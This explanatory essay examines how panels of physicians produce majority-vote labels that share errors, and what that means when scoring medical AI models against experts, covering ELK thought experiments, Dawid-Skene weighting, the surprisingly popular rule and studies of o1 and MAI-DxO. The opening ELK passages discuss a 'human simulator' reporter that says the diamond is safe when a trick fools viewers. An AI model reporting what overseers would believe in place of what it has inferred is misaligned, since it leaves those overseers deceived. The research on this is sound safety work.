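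Training could produce two different reporters. A "direct translator" translates what the predictor has inferred about the room into human terms. A "human simulator" reports what a person watching the footage would conclude. The two give the same answer on every example that people label correctly, so the labels can't be used to tell them apart. When a trick is good enough to fool any viewer, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

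Mistaken labels make matters worse because they reward the human simulator for reproducing the mistake and deny the direct translator the reward for being right. A physician panel creates the same incentive, since a model that predicts the vote will outscore one that reports the disease. Voting may even strengthen this incentive by removing much of the unpredictable random error and leaving the shared errors, which a model can learn.

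Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to improve the labels. In one, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the other viewers, and then labels the footage knowing what really happened. This resembles labelling a file with its biopsy result, and it penalises a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer. But it would not penalise a reporter that simulates a better-informed person, and that reporter would later fail on tricks that no person understands. The researchers found a similar problem when AI assistants helped people understand more.

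Another proposal, discussed in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, is to change training to reward reporters whose answers vary more, on the theory that a human simulator would too readily report that all is well. But a human simulator could vary its answers by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a viewer would consider possible. Its answers would still leave out what the predictor had inferred.

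These thought experiments are meant to find any case in which a training method could fail. They don't establish that ordinary training produces human simulators. In experiments by Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, strong models trained on a weaker model's answers outperformed the weaker model, so they can't have copied all of its mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues were fairly optimistic about handling mistaken labels. They suggested penalising only those answers that people are confident are wrong, training an AI critic to point out how a labeller might be mistaken, and rechecking the few examples that influence the model most. But the error rate they thought tolerable was low, well below one in 10,000 for an honest reporter that needed 10,000 examples to learn from. A panel that is wrong on one case in five has a far higher error rate, and using only confident labels won't help much on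 files that make physicians confident of the wrong diagnosis.

### Scores that allow for disagreement

Researchers can use majority votes without trusting every majority label equally. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) start with a simple model of an expert taking a test. If 60% of experts give the majority answer to a question, another expert with the same training has about a 60% chance of giving it too. On 100 such questions, that expert can expect to score about 60% and has almost no chance of reaching 80%. Someone guessing between two answers can expect to score 50%, so a test full of narrow majorities will hardly separate experts from guessers.

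They checked this on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled. On average, three other radiologists matched the label 95% of the time when the five were unanimous and 63% of the time when the five split three to two. The researchers also scored several AI models using F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the positive cases and raises few false alarms.

For medical devices visible on the X-ray, such as tubes, the radiologists' F1 was 0.98 on the unanimous images, compared with 0.76 for Google's Gemini 3. On the images with a three-to-two split, Gemini 3 scored slightly higher than the radiologists, 0.75 to 0.72. The labels set by narrow majorities hid a large gap in skill. They also made the older Gemini 2.5 look better than Gemini 3, reversing the order of the two models.

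The most striking scores are for an enlarged heart. The radiologists scored only slightly higher than Gemini 3 over all 500 images (0.68 to 0.66), but much higher on the 162 unanimous images (0.70 to 0.35). The second gap is less reliable, because only about six of those images were positive, so a few mistakes could change the score a lot. On the same 162 images, the radiologists were 98% accurate and Gemini 3 was 91% accurate.

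Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of expert agreement and giving more weight to cases where experts agree. In the first version of their paper, *The Evaluation Gap in Medicine, AI and LLMs* (2026), they called this critical when overall performance drops below 80%.

The advice guards against overrating a weak model, but not against underrating a model that is better than the panel. Elangovan and colleagues define the correct answer as the majority label, so a mistake that all five radiologists share counts as a correct answer with high certainty. In the mixture of ordinary and misleading files, about 5% of unanimous labels would be wrong, nearly all of them on misleading files. On these unanimous cases, which look the most reliable, a perfect model would match about 95% of the labels, while the model that fails on every misleading file would match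 almost 100%.

Majority labels can also overstate a model's performance. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) studied models that classify skin conditions from photographs, using dermatologists' ranked lists of possible diagnoses. The usual method merges the lists into one label and treats it as certain. Stutz and colleagues instead calculated how plausible each diagnosis was, given the lists and an assumed level of reliability for the dermatologists. They found that the usual method had severely overestimated the models' performance. The adjusted scores could shift by several percentage points depending on the assumed reliability, enough to affect which model looked best. The researchers had no independent way to decide which assumption was right.

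In an earlier proposal, *Discrepancy Ratio*, Lovchinsky, Daks and colleagues (2020) compared a model's answers with those of individual annotators rather than with a single label, and accounted for how much the annotators disagreed with one another. On two medical imaging tasks, they concluded that their models far exceeded the average expert and also beat the best expert in the data.

When physicians are usually right and make independent errors, a model that agrees with them more than they agree with each other is probably the better diagnostician. For example, two physicians who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of cases with two possible answers. A model that is right 90% of the time agrees with each of them on 74%, and a perfect model on 80%. The comparison fails on the misleading files. Physicians who are each right on 30% of those files agree with one another on 58% of them,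 while a perfect model agrees with each physician on only 30%.

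## Whether experts make the same mistakes, and whether better ways of combining votes help

The misleading files in the earlier examples were hypothetical. To find out how often real panels face such files, researchers have to compare the experts' answers with tissue samples or a more detailed scan. Even if experts share many mistakes, a better way of combining their votes might still produce a correct label.

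### When agreement adds evidence

In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how much weight a layperson should give to the number of experts on each side of a dispute. One of his examples is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Someone who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing more from a follower's agreement, even though the follower is just as reliable as the guru.

Goldman stated the point in terms of probability. Suppose physician X favours a diagnosis and physician Y agrees. Y's agreement makes the diagnosis more likely only if

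*P*(Y agrees | X is right) > *P*(Y agrees | X is wrong).

Y's agreement with X multiplies the odds that X is right by the probability that Y agrees when X is right, divided by the probability that Y agrees when X is wrong. If Y agrees 80% of the time when X is right and 40% of the time when X is wrong, Y's agreement doubles the odds. If Y agrees 80% of the time in both cases, the odds don't change.

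This can happen even if Y doesn't copy X, because both may have taken their ideas from the same third parties, which Goldman thought extremely common among people in the same field. Y's agreement does count if Y gathered separate evidence, or looked for flaws in X's reasons and found none. He concluded that a smaller group of experts can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable or more independent of one another.

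David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but denies that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions holds in general. He argues that its formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Zach Barnett focuses instead on whether the agreement was predictable. He argues that if someone could have been certain in advance that any number of experts would reach the same conclusion, their shared belief is no stronger evidence than one of their opinions.

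Barnett's test is useful for panels because its outcome can vary from file to file. On files with the misleading laboratory result described earlier, five physicians' agreement may be predictable, in which case their five votes provide little more evidence than one vote. On other files, their agreement may be much less predictable.

### Comparing experts with tissue and scans

Dentists use X-rays to look for apical periodontitis, an inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) collects studies that show how much of this disease an X-ray misses. In one series of 67 teeth from human cadavers, readers examined the images without knowing what the tissue showed. They found 16% of the diseased sites on a single film, 27% on a single digital image and 38% on digital images taken from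 different angles. On cone-beam CT, a three-dimensional scan, they found 89%.

The misses follow a pattern. In a simulation built from a jaw scan, lesions inside the spongy bone were invisible if they were smaller than 1 mm at the incisors or 3 mm at the molars, so other readers looking at the same film would miss them too.

A majority vote would not help with single digital images, whether the misses were random or shared. If three readers each had an independent 27% chance of noticing any given lesion, at least two of them would notice it only 18% of the time. If they all noticed the same lesions, the majority would find 27%. Counting a tooth as diseased when any one reader flags it would find 61% of the lesions if the misses were random, but 27% if the other lesions don't show on the image.

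These figures probably exaggerate the problem in ordinary practice, since the human tissue evidence comes from only two series of cadavers. In a study of 1,508 teeth in living patients, a single X-ray showed 55% of the lesions visible on cone-beam CT. But cone-beam CT also misses some disease, so the true share could be lower.

Agreement between experts doesn't prove that they are right. Two specialists who separately read 1,717 X-rays agreed on 78% of the teeth, but some of those teeth may have had lesions that neither could see.

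Alkhattab and Bokhary then looked at how 44 AI studies of this disease decided what was correct. In 33 of them, the reference standard was an expert's reading of the same image the model received, and in another the reference could not be determined. Only eight used an independent reference: five used cone-beam CT, one used tissue and two used the later result of treatment. The last two tested whether a model could predict the outcome of treatment, not detect the disease. None of the 11 studies of models that read cone-beam CT had a reference independent of the scan.

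The review is narrative, so these counts describe only the studies its search found. An AI system helped with screening and coding, but the reviewers checked each classification of a reference standard against the study's text.

They also work out what a good score against such labels could mean. Suppose a model flags 90% of the teeth that readers call diseased and 2% of those they call healthy, and the readers themselves detect 27% of the disease. If the model's answers are related to the disease only through the readers' labels, the share of diseased teeth it finds is

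0.90 × 0.27 + 0.02 × 0.73 ≈ 0.26.

The study would report a sensitivity of 90% for a model that finds about 26% of the disease. Alkhattab and Bokhary present this as a scenario and warn against using it to correct published scores. A model that notices lesions the readers miss would find more than 26%, and one that misses the same lesions they do would find slightly less. Comparing the model only with the readers doesn't show which is the case.

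One family of commercial software has been tested against both kinds of reference. It found 92.3% of the lesions when the reference was a reading of the same X-rays by an expert and a trainee, and 47.9% when the reference was cone-beam CT. Clinicians found 65.3% in the CT test. The two tests used different patients, and one test included only 60 teeth, so the choice of reference may not explain the whole difference.

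A model may be able to detect disease that readers cannot see. Alkhattab and Bokhary cite a study in which computed measures of image texture distinguished diseased areas from healthy ones on X-rays where the disease was invisible to readers. A model could learn to use these texture differences, but only if its training labels came from a source other than readings of the X-rays.

Varadarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting optical coherence tomography-derived diabetic macular edema grades from fundus photographs*, used that kind of label to train a model to detect swelling at the centre of the retina in people with diabetes. Optical coherence tomography, a three-dimensional scan, shows the swelling directly, but few screening sites have the equipment. Screening programmes instead look for deposits called hard exudates on ordinary photographs of the retina and treat them as a sign of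 swelling. The researchers trained their model to predict the scan-based diagnosis from the photographs.

The model detected 85% of the eyes with swelling and correctly ruled out swelling in 80% of those without it. Three retinal specialists who read the photographs detected 82–85% of the eyes with swelling but ruled it out in only 45–50% of those without it. When the model flagged an eye, it was right 61% of the time, compared with 36–38% for the specialists.

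Out of every 100 eyes without swelling, each specialist wrongly flagged at least 50 and the model wrongly flagged 20. So for each specialist, the model must have correctly classified at least 30 eyes that the specialist got wrong. If that specialist had supplied the labels, the model would have been marked wrong on all of those eyes. A majority vote wouldn't have helped much, because three readers who each wrongly flag 50–55% of healthy eyes will together flag about the same share, whether their errors are independent or identical.

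The specialists may have applied the screening rule correctly. A deposit is an unreliable sign of swelling, so everyone who relies on it will make the same mistakes. The photographs contained better evidence, and the model learned to use it because its labels came from the scan.

We can't tell from these two examples how common shared errors are across medicine. Researchers could study these cases because a better test existed, and people tend to develop one where the usual test is known to be weak. In the mammogram study described earlier, voting helped, but less than it would have if the readers' errors had been fully independent, so they seem to have been partly random and partly shared.

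Comparisons across whole fields are harder to interpret. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence for detecting gastrointestinal luminal pathologies* (Parkash, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2022) pooled studies of AI models that look for disease in the digestive tract. Sensitivity was 90.5% in studies that used expert opinion as the reference and 79.8% in studies that used tissue. A gap in this direction would be expected if the models miss the same cases as the experts, but the 95% confidence interval for the tissue figure runs from 38% to 96%, and the two groups of studies tested different models on different patients.

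### When a second panel changes the result

Often the only way to check one panel is to compare it with another. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, tested how much a study's conclusion can change when a new panel labels the same images. They asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to judge whether 50 X-rays showed arthritis of the knee. Each student did the task once with an AI assistant and once without, in random order and at least four weeks apart. The assistant was a small model trained on other images from the same public collection. It matched the original label on 35 of the 50 images.

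The students matched the collection's own labels 60.4% of the time alone and 65.3% of the time with the assistant, a statistically significant difference. A radiologist and two trainee radiologists then graded the images without seeing the original labels or the assistant's answers, and met to settle disagreements. They put 23 of the 50 images in an uncertain grade between healthy and arthritic. On the other 27, the students scored 78.4% alone and 80.8% with the assistant. The main statistical test no longer showed a significant benefit, but a secondary test still did.

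On the same 27 images, the original labels also gave a small and non-significant benefit. The change therefore came mostly from leaving out the 23 uncertain images, and it doesn't show that errors in the original labels had made the assistant look useful. To include the uncertain images, Baltay and colleagues scored all 50 again, treating the uncertain ones first as healthy and then as arthritic, and found no significant benefit either way.

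Most of the apparent benefit came from those 23 images. The assistant moved students towards the collection's label 116 times on these images and away from it 26 times. But the study doesn't show that the assistant had learned the collection's mistakes. Where the new panel disagreed with the collection's label, the assistant's answer matched that label less often than on other images.

The new panel read the same X-rays as the students and the assistant, so its labels weren't an independent reference in the sense that a biopsy is. Baltay and colleagues call the labels independent because the panel hadn't seen the old ones. The panel's members also agreed poorly before their meeting, and the researchers say the new panel may simply have graded more severely than the old one. The participants were teenagers with no medical training, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about physicians.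 The study does show that replacing one set of expert labels with another can remove a statistically significant result, but not which set is closer to the truth.

### Letting experts discuss the case

Adjudication is the most common way to improve on a plain vote. In a careful version described in *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (Schaekermann, Cai and colleagues, 2020), three retina specialists each labelled 499 photographs of the eye. When they disagreed about an image, they took turns reviewing it again, writing down their reasons and changing their labels if another specialist had persuaded them. They stopped when all three agreed, or after five further reviews each.

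Discussion of this kind can correct mistakes that voting would keep. The specialists disagreed partly because new blood vessels around the optic disc were visible only with a dark-red filter. A specialist who had turned the filter on could tell the other two, who might otherwise have outvoted a correct diagnosis.

The three specialists never discussed the 329 of 499 images on which they had agreed from the start. The study had no independent reference, so nobody knows how many of those shared labels were wrong. The earlier mixture of ordinary and misleading files illustrates how shared errors can survive discussion. Each physician was right on only 30% of the misleading files, and a majority of three would be right on 83% of all files. If discussion then settled every disagreement correctly, 96% of the labels would be right. Most of the remaining errors would be on misleading files, because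 all three physicians would choose the same wrong diagnosis on about a third of those.

Discussion is unlikely to settle every disagreement correctly. In about 70% of the misleading files on which the three physicians disagree, only one of them is right and has to persuade the other two.

To catch mistakes that nobody on the panel noticed, researchers need a reason other than disagreement to reopen a case. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, used an AI model for this. They collected chatbot answers to medical questions, divided them into sections, and asked medical professionals, students in medical fields and AI researchers to mark sections that contained factual errors. Of the 1,741 sections with at least two reviewers, the reviewers disagreed about 402. They agreed about the other 1,339 and found an error in only six of them.

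GPT-5, acting as a judge, flagged another 389 sections that no reviewer had marked. Cecil and Freedman sent these, the disputed sections and a few others to a new group of medical experts and to a new group of fact-checkers who compared the claims with published sources. Measured against either group's decisions, a single original reviewer had found only about 20% of the errors. The rate was also low for the medical professionals among the original reviewers.

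How accurate the AI judge appeared depended heavily on the labels used to score it. Only 2% of its flags counted as correct when Cecil and Freedman scored them against the sections on which the first reviewers agreed, but 90% did when they added the decisions of either new group.

The 90% figure probably overstates how well the judge performed. The new groups examined sections chosen partly from its flags, and they read its comments before making their final decisions, so a persuasive but mistaken comment could have swayed them. They also sometimes counted faulty citations and missing information as errors, which the first reviewers had not been asked to look for. New runs of the judge, whose flags nobody had adjudicated, scored lower but still found far more errors than a single reviewer did.

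The new groups' judgments weren't definitive either. When two medical experts judged the same section, they agreed 81% of the time, and two fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time. Nearly all of the medical experts' agreement was on sections that both thought contained an error. Given how often they gave that answer, they agreed little more than chance would predict.

Even so, the low detection rate is a problem for majority voting whether or not experts make the same mistakes. If three reviewers each independently notice 21% of the errors, a majority will notice only 11% of them. Flagging a section when any one reviewer objects would catch 51%. When experts miss most errors, checking every objection makes more sense than taking a vote.

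### Giving better experts more weight

A panel's votes might also produce better labels if the more accurate members counted for more. Dawid and Skene gave their names to a statistical method that estimates each expert's accuracy without knowing any of the true answers. A simple version works as follows:

1. Give every case a provisional label, usually the majority vote.
2. Treat those labels as true, and calculate how often each expert makes each kind of mistake and how common each answer is.
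3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability of each answer on every case, giving more weight to experts who seem to make fewer mistakes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

The method can make a minority answer win. Suppose two diagnoses are equally common and four physicians make independent errors. One physician, who is right 90% of the time, chooses the first diagnosis. The other three, who are each right 60% of the time, choose the second. The first physician's vote multiplies the odds of the first diagnosis by 0.9/0.1 = 9, while the other three votes together multiply the odds of the second by (0.6/0.4)³, or about 3.4. The first diagnosis is therefore more likely to be correct.

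The method can fail when some experts make the same mistakes. Suppose physicians A, B and C follow the same rule of thumb, so they always give the same answer and are right on 80% of cases. D and E are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors. A, B and C always form the majority, so their answer becomes the provisional label on every case, and Step 2 estimates their accuracy at 100%. D and E each match the label when they and the trio are both right or both wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. Step 3 therefore gives almost all the weight to A, B and C, and the labels never change.

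The method rates the three worst physicians as perfect and the two best lower. The final labels are right 80% of the time, the same as with a plain vote. If the researchers had known about the rule of thumb, they could have counted A, B and C as one voter. A majority vote among that voter, D and E would have been right 95% of the time.

Step 3 of the method wrongly assumes that experts err independently once the true answer is fixed. If they did, three physicians who always agreed would be excellent. Researchers can partly test this assumption. If D and E were each right 74% of the time and erred independently, they would agree on about 62% of cases, but they actually agree on 82%. The gap shows that some of the physicians err together, but not which ones, because the votes would look the same if A, B and C were always right and D and E tended to make the same mistakes.

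More elaborate versions allow for correlated errors, but someone has to specify in advance how the errors are correlated. Olayinka notes that this choice can substantially change the estimated accuracies. The breast-cancer dataset NuCLS includes labels inferred from several pathologists with a procedure like Dawid and Skene's. Olayinka cautions that these labels are a product of the statistical model, not a verified biological truth.

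### Asking experts to predict the vote

In 2017 Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed a rule that can overturn even a large majority. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how the other experts will answer. The rule chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than the experts predicted on average.

In the example of the five physicians, the four who choose the familiar diagnosis might each expect 5% of physicians to choose the rarer one. The fifth has spotted the symptom that the familiar diagnosis can't explain but knows that most colleagues will overlook it, and predicts 20%. The calculation looks like this:

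| | Familiar diagnosis | Rarer diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share of the vote | 80% | 20% |
| Average predicted share | 92% | 8% |
| Difference | −12 points | +12 points |

The rarer diagnosis wins with one vote out of five, and the biopsy supports it.

The rule works because informed and uninformed experts expect different vote shares. Suppose 20% of physicians choose the rarer diagnosis when it is correct and 3% when it is wrong, and all of them know these figures. A physician who isn't sure which disease the patient has will predict a share between 3% and 20%. If the rarer diagnosis is correct, the actual share in a large group will be about 20%, above the average prediction. If it is wrong, the share will be about 3%, below the average prediction. The rule therefore gives the right answer in both cases, even though most physicians are wrong when the rarer diagnosis is correct.

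Small panels are a problem because one mistaken vote changes the share a lot. With five physicians, at least one will choose the rarer diagnosis by mistake on 14% of the files where the familiar one is correct. One vote is 20% of the panel, so the rule would switch to the rarer diagnosis on all of those files. If 10% of patients have the rarer disease, the rule would be wrong about two-thirds of the times it overturned the majority. Most diagnostic panels have only two or three members, so the rule is better suited to large surveys of physicians.

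It also depends on what dissenters know. A physician with a mistaken theory may realise that few colleagues accept it and predict a low share of the vote for it, just as the fifth physician did for the correct diagnosis. The votes and predictions from a single case could be identical for both dissenters, so researchers would need to know how often such minorities had been right before to tell them apart.

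### When nobody on the panel has the answer

Suppose two patients have files that look alike to all five physicians. The panel unanimously chooses the familiar diagnosis for both, with the same confidence and the same predictions of how the panel will vote, but one patient has the rarer disease. Any rule that uses only the physicians' reports will give both patients the same label, so at least one label will be wrong. This holds whether the rule counts the votes equally, weights them by estimated accuracy or compares them with the predictions. Under the surprisingly popular rule, an answer with no votes cannot exceed its predicted share.

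A researcher could still overrule unanimous panels on a certain kind of file, for instance if biopsies had shown that such panels were usually wrong, but the correction would then come from the biopsies. Similarly, readers can correctly label a lesion too small to appear on an X-ray only after someone gives them a better image.

Discussion can do more than a formula for combining votes because it can add an answer that nobody on the panel had thought of. A physician may think of the rarer disease while explaining the case to someone else, or after hearing AI models debate it, and a new vote can then record it. If still nobody thinks of it, the label has to come from outside the panel, for example from what later happens to the patient.

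## Clinical studies in which models outperformed physicians, and how each decided what was correct

A panel's majority vote always matches the label it produces, so a study that treats that label as correct can't show a model outperforming the panel. To show that a model outperformed physicians, researchers must take the correct answers from another source or compare the model with physicians who weren't on the panel. Two research groups reported in *Science* in 2026 that a model had outperformed physicians, and they used several different sources for the correct answers.

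### Emergency patients in Boston

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's models with physicians on several kinds of task. The task closest to ordinary practice used the records of 76 emergency room patients at a Boston hospital. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, and two experienced internal medicine physicians read extracts from each record and each listed up to five possible diagnoses.

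They did this for three moments in each patient's stay: at triage, when a nurse decides how urgently the patient needs a doctor; after the emergency physician's examination; and on admission to a ward or intensive care. Two other physicians graded the lists from 0 to 5 without knowing which came from a model. A grade of 4 or 5 meant that the list contained the exact diagnosis or a very close one. These are the shares of lists that earned a 4 or 5:

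| | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 succeeded on nine more patients than one physician and 13 more than the other. By admission, its lead had shrunk to two patients over the first physician and nine over the second. Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences only at the two stages before admission.

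According to an earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), the two physicians who graded the lists compared them with final diagnoses they had set themselves. Before grading anything, each had read the patient's entire record, including follow-up visits, and written down the final diagnosis. They settled disagreements in person.

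The reference standard was therefore a panel of two with adjudication, but its members had far more information about each case than o1 did. At triage, o1 had little more than the nurse's notes and the patient's age, sex, main complaint and vital signs. The graders could also see later test results and how the illness developed. Even if every physician in the hospital had picked the wrong disease from the triage notes, the graders could still have determined from the full record that o1 was right.

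A diagnosis based on the whole record does not depend on the two competing physicians' answers, but it does depend on which tests the treating doctors chose to order. A disease that none of them considered may never appear in the record. If o1 had named such a disease, the graders would probably have marked it wrong.

The graders also had to judge whether each list contained the final diagnosis, and they initially gave the same grade to only 54% of the 911 lists compared. They settled their differences by discussion. Many of those differences may have been between neighbouring grades, which matter only when the cut-off falls between them. Favouritism probably doesn't explain o1's lead, because one grader couldn't tell whether the author was a person or a model for 84% of the lists, and the other couldn't tell for 94%.

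Checking a list for a known diagnosis is also much easier than making the diagnosis. A grader who would have missed the disease at triage can still recognise its name on a list, so physicians can score a model that diagnoses better than they do, as long as someone has already established the correct diagnosis.

### When experts write the marking scheme

The same paper includes a test in which no later event established the answer. Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview, an early version of o1, five written cases and asked how it would manage each patient. An earlier research team had developed the cases and the scoring rubric with 25 physician experts, using consensus methods. Two physicians scored the model's answers against that rubric.

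The median score was 89% for o1-preview, 34% for physicians with the usual reference tools, and 41% for physicians who could also use GPT-4. This lead is much larger than the one in the emergency room, but it supports a weaker conclusion about who knows more, because a step that the experts left out of the rubric earns no points, however much it would help the patient. Even a score of 100% could not show that the model had thought of something better than what the experts rewarded. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of chatbots' answers to health questions, also uses criteria that physicians wrote.

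The management result supports expert consensus in one respect. If the rubric is sound, 25 experts working together identified many steps that individual physicians missed. The size of the gap is less certain, because there were only five cases and the physicians' scores came from the earlier study, so different people may have graded them.

In a third task, a better answer could lose marks. Brodeur and colleagues asked o1-preview which test to order next in 136 published cases, and two physicians compared its plan with what the hospital had done. According to the earlier version of the paper, a plan nearly identical to the hospital's scored two points, and a plan that would have been helpful or would have reached the diagnosis through a different test scored one. A quicker or safer route to the diagnosis could therefore score only one point. The model scored two points on 87.5% of the cases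 and one point on another 11%, but the scores don't show whether any of that 11% were improvements on the hospital's plan.

The model showed no significant advantage over physicians in identifying dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. On a set of teaching cases, it included a median of 92% of the diagnoses on lists that three physicians had verified.

### Microsoft's stepwise test

Real patients don't arrive with a complete file, so part of diagnosis is choosing what to ask. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tests that choice with 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published each case with its final diagnosis.

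The participant, a physician or an AI system, starts with a summary of two or three sentences and can then ask about the patient's history or order specific tests. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the whole case file and reveals only what the participant asks for. When ready, the participant commits to one diagnosis, and another language model, called the Judge, compares it with the published diagnosis on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, meaning that the participant identified the main disease and any missing detail would leave the treatment largely unchanged.

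Participants often ordered tests that the published article didn't mention. At first the Gatekeeper replied that the result wasn't available, but this hinted that the participant was on the wrong track. Nori and colleagues therefore had the Gatekeeper invent a result consistent with the rest of the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies, flagged eight as potentially problematic, and concluded that none had given away the diagnosis.

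Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five physicians, who respectively keep a ranked list of likely diseases, choose tests, argue against the leading diagnosis, watch the cost and check the others' work. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, pursued a reaction to antibiotics as the cause, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked the patient about hand sanitiser, confirmed the poisoning with a laboratory test and spent $795.

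With o3 as the underlying model, MAI-DxO was right on about 80% of the cases in a low-cost setting and 85.5% in its most accurate one. Alone, o3 was right on 78.6%, so most of the lead over physicians came from the underlying model rather than the arrangement of roles. The physicians were 21 generalists from the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience. They averaged 19.9% on the 56 most recent cases, and the best of them reached 41%.

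Nori and colleagues had put those physicians under an unusual handicap by telling them not to use search engines, language models or any other online medical source, because they could have found the published cases there. The version published in *Science* on 22 October 2026 relaxed this rule. According to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, physicians could consult reference materials and were right on 36.1% of the journal cases, while MAI-DxO was right on 83.2%. The reference materials may not explain the physicians' whole rise from 19.9%, since the earlier group had attempted only 56 of the 304 cases.

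The Judge, o3, might have favoured MAI-DxO's answers because that system was also built on o3. To check, Nori and colleagues had physicians regrade 112 diagnoses, half from MAI-DxO and half from people. The physicians disagreed with the Judge on five, and in four of those they thought its grade was too strict. Any favouritism would have to be small compared with a gap of more than 40 points.

The published diagnosis is often a strong reference standard. In one 2022 journal case, for example, a blood test for the hormone FGF23 confirmed why the patient's phosphate was low, and a physician's vote could not have changed that result. The test serves the same purpose as the biopsy in the example of the five physicians, except that the participants could have ordered the blood test themselves.

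### Errors in the records

The *Science* version of the Microsoft study added 325 cases of patients admitted to hospital from an emergency department. MAI-DxO was right on 80.3% and the physicians on 46.8%. These patients are more ordinary than those in the journal's cases, but their reference diagnoses seem less reliable. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that clinicians reviewed 71 of the cases and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13 (18%).

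If the diagnoses that nobody reviewed were wrong just as often, a system that was always right would match only about 82% of them, barely more than MAI-DxO's actual score. Like a panel's mistakes, errors in the records could make MAI-DxO's score too high if it shared them and too low if it didn't. The same applies to the physicians' score. The 82% figure is uncertain, though, because 71 cases are a small sample, the clinicians may have chosen the doubtful ones, and some corrections may have been too minor to affect a score.

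A final diagnosis can be wrong, but it tests a physician's first answer better than another physician's first answer would, because it is based on information that arrived later.

### What each score can show

The results are easier to interpret when sorted by the source of the correct answer:

| Test | Source of the correct answer | Model | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76 Boston emergency patients, at triage | Two physicians who read the whole record | 67.1% | 55.3% and 50.0% |
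| 304 journal cases | Diagnosis published with the case | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 emergency records | Final diagnosis in the file, which clinicians checked in 71 cases | 80.3% | 46.8% |
| Five management cases | Rubric developed with 25 experts | 89% | 34% |
| Next test to order in 136 journal cases | What the hospital did | 87.5% | No comparison |

When a study uses the final diagnosis as the correct answer, it tests the physicians' judgment as well as the model's. Researchers could have any panel vote on the same case files, then measure how often the majority was right and see which of the model's correct answers it would have rejected.

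When experts supply the correct answers, the test can't detect the experts' mistakes. A model that scores 89% on the management cases may disagree with the experts on the remaining 11% because it is wrong or because they are, and its score would be the same either way. The model's large lead over individual physicians shows that it is better than they are at giving answers that a group of experts would approve.

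This matters for claims that a model is "superhuman". Brodeur and colleagues used that word throughout the earlier version of their paper but dropped it from the final title. The emergency results can support the claim that o1 diagnosed these patients better than two particular physicians, but the management results can't show that o1-preview is better than the 25 experts, because those experts' judgment defined a perfect score.

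### How far the results reach

Both studies tested performance on text alone. Brodeur and colleagues point out that doctors also rely on what they see and hear, such as how distressed a patient is. The competing physicians lacked this information, so they may have done worse than they would have at the bedside. The model also depended on other people's observations. By the time of admission, the extracts it read included the treating doctors' assessment and plan.

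This objection is serious for a hospital considering the model, but less so for a researcher labeling data. The 2013 review of diagnostic panels found that nearly all worked from written summaries. If a model reads such summaries better than the panel does, the panel's labels are unreliable, even if the same physicians would do better in person.

The journal cases are a bigger problem for the headline numbers, because the journal chose them for being difficult and instructive. A physician who guesses a common disease, which is sensible in a clinic, will usually be wrong on them. Nori and colleagues note that none of the patients were healthy or had a harmless condition, so the test couldn't measure false alarms. The gap between the systems and physicians was smaller on more ordinary patients, falling from 47 percentage points on the journal cases to 34 on Microsoft's emergency cases and between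 12 and 17 at triage in Boston. The systems and physicians also differed between these tests, so the selection of cases may account for only part of the change.

A model might do well on a published case because its training data included it. Brodeur and colleagues looked for signs of this in 143 journal cases and found that o1-preview listed the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of cases published before its training data ended and 73.5% of later ones. The difference was not significant, though there were few later cases. Most of the 56 cases in Microsoft's held-out set were published after the models' training data ended, and MAI-DxO did about as well on that set as on the other cases. The Boston emergency records were never public, so memorisation can't explain o1's lead there.

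The choice of physicians is the weakest part of the evidence about majority labels. The Microsoft study used generalists, whereas a case such as a rare cancer would go to specialists for labelling. Nori and colleagues ask whether the right comparison would be a whole hospital team of generalists and specialists. A panel of specialists in the relevant field would surely have recognised more of the journal's cases, but the study didn't measure how many more. Nobody knows which specialists an undiagnosed patient needs, but researchers who assemble a panel after the diagnosis is known can choose the right ones.

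The results may, however, understate how often a current model would be correct when a physician was not, because the models tested are old. OpenAI had replaced o1 with newer models well before the *Science* paper appeared, and Brodeur and colleagues expect newer ones to do at least as well. That is a forecast, and another model might make different mistakes.

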